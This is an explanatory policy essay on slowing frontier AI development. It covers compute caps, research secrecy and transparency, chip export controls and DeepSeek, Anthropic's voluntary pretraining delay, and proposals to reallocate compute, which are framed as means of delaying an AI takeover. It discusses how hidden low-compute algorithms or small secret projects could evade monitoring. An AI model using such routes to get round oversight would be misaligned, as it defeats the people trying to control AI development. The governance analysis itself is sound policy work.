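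How much harder AI 2040 becomes depends on how steeply algorithmic gains grow with compute. The transformer's advantage grew about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If future algorithms behave similarly, a millionfold increase would multiply their gains by about 190, and a crude first attempt would then beat the best existing method. For the growing networks of Chen and colleagues, the same increase would slightly less than double the gain. Forethought calls its evidence that crude first attempts will fail "moderate", which seems fair because the conclusion rests on one very steep case and several shallow ones.

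An algorithm that works only at large scale is harder to keep from being discovered, but the plan doesn't require preventing every discovery. Its rules apply to what companies use in monitored data centres, and the use of such an algorithm is easier to police. Inspectors might well catch a company that used a banned algorithm in a run of 10^30 FLOP, and an algorithm that works only at that scale is useless to a small secret project.

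### A discovery that needs little compute

Policing use fails if somebody finds an algorithm that needs very little compute. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, quoting Byrnes in support, argued that AI 2040 does nothing to prevent this and that researchers would probably publish such an algorithm. Scher and colleagues concede that MIRI's cap has much the same weakness. They write that their agreement would not survive if an approach that needs far less compute succeeded, so they would extend the research restrictions to other approaches that seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

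In the same discussion, another reader thought the danger unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on compute. That figure is close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to two scale-dependent changes, but both figures are shares of past progress, not the probability that the next important algorithm will need a lot of compute.

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote AI 2040, thinks the first useful version of such a method will need a large cluster. If he is right, it would first become dangerous in monitored data centres, and governments would have some warning. But total research transparency would also let everyone else start making the method more efficient that same day.

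Limits on chips also would not prevent the discovery of a low-compute method. At peak speed, the 16 H100s that MIRI's proposal would leave unmonitored could repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper in about 42 minutes. Anybody who takes the possibility of such a method seriously therefore has to consider restricting research and show that the restrictions would work.

### Secrecy and restrictions on research

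Scher and colleagues hope that governments can enforce research restrictions by monitoring the people able to do the research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Governments would interview these people, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

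Counting skilled people will become less useful as AI does more of the work. In May 2026, Prime Intellect ran an experiment in which two AI agents improved an optimizer, and a group with 16 chips could repeat it in about five weeks. The agents were making small improvements to a small model, which is far from inventing a new kind of AI. But as such agents become more capable, a secret project will need fewer people, which leaves fewer to count or interview. Scher and colleagues want their agreement in place before AI can automate AI research, partly because faster algorithmic progress could offset the limits on hardware.

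Restrictions on publishing would be easier to enforce than restrictions on thinking. The commenter who raised the low-compute problem proposed limiting access to advanced AI knowledge to researchers with a security clearance and making it a serious crime to spread that knowledge. Under this proposal, American and Chinese officials would always be present in each other's laboratories. The commenter cited as a precedent the secrecy that the United States has imposed on military radar since the Second World War.

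Another participant asked what would happen if such a laboratory found an extremely efficient algorithm. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from small groups, but both governments would know it, and each could secretly run a superintelligence on a small number of chips. For the deal to hold, each government would have to refuse to do this without being able to check on the other. That would require much more confidence in the danger than the original agreement did.

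Kokotajlo replied that limits on what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, on top of the usual harms of restricting speech. He was open to stricter rules if governments had the will and could find a way to reduce these harms. His group's plan instead calls for transparency, which *Total research transparency would be nice* describes as letting everyone see roughly everything an AI researcher can see, including training code, architecture designs and scaling curves.

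The AI Futures Project also expects companies to put less effort into finding algorithms they would have to give away. This is plausible for a company that spends billions of dollars on research. But the commenter pointed out that Google researchers published the transformer freely, and that OpenAI and Anthropic built on it. University researchers have always worked to publish. Openness could therefore reduce discoveries at the largest companies and still speed up everyone else.

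Limits on research also require someone to decide which research is too dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* supports public knowledge of how AI works but objects that the plan contains no procedures for making such decisions. MIRI's draft would require similar judgements at a much lower level of compute. An improved dataset or a more stable way to train large networks could raise capabilities as much as a new architecture, and all of these have ordinary commercial uses. A broad rule would stop a lot of harmless work, while a narrow one might miss the gains from better data.

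### DeepSeek and export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These controls limit how many chips Chinese developers can get, which affects both the size of their largest training run and the number of experiments they can do. A cap on the compute used in a single run doesn't limit the number of experiments. Under a 10^24 FLOP cap, a company with 100,000 H100s could in principle complete eight runs of the maximum size every day.

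The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known test of the controls. In December 2024, it reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. NVIDIA had designed the H800 for the Chinese market, slowing the links between chips to comply with the original rules. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links and used a mixture-of-experts design that needed only 37 billion of the model's parameters for each token. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens would therefore have taken about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek then built R1, its rival to OpenAI's o1, on V3.

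DeepSeek could buy the H800 legally until the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023, so the case shows what a capable team could do under controls that had gaps. Many people concluded that the controls had failed, but the case doesn't show what the same team would have done with ten times as many chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but the ban on advanced chips was.

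DeepSeek's case supports Barnett's conclusion that limits on hardware would probably not slow algorithmic research dramatically. The shortage of hardware may even have led DeepSeek to focus its research on efficiency. The forecasts of Whitfill and colleagues imply the opposite of Barnett's conclusion, but mostly because the researchers built that assumption into their model.

Export controls could still limit how much a country gains from its algorithms. Josephson argues that only developers with enough compute can get the largest algorithmic gains, of 10- to 50-fold or more. Suppose two developers know the same algorithm, its gain grows as C^0.2, where C is compute, and one developer has 100 times as much compute as the other. The algorithm is then worth 2.5 times as much to the developer with more compute, so that developer's lead in effective compute is 250-fold. On this account, the controls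 preserve a lead in capability but don't prevent discoveries. They also don't keep the other country below a fixed level of danger, and that country can get around part of its disadvantage by downloading open weights or distilling a stronger model.

### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had voluntarily put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

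Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated the effect the following month, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In their model, the six-week training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the delay's length. An effect this small makes sense if research sets the pace of progress. Anthropic's researchers kept working, as did other companies. Anthropic's chips were free for other experiments, and whatever its researchers learned in those weeks could go into the delayed model.

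The same group expects much more from a limit on experimental compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move chips from capabilities research to other work, such as safety research and serving customers. In one example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

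Both estimates depend on how badly research suffers without experiments, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle. If AI researchers can replace most experiments with careful thought, the estimate of a year is too optimistic. If they can't, the cap would achieve far more than delaying any single training run. The chips would also keep earning money from customers, which reduces the cap's cost.

Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement. Their cap would also be hard to check from outside. A training run occupies thousands of chips for months, but an experiment on a new algorithm can look much like safety research or ordinary product testing. They therefore want companies to regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and they want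 independent auditors to verify the figures.
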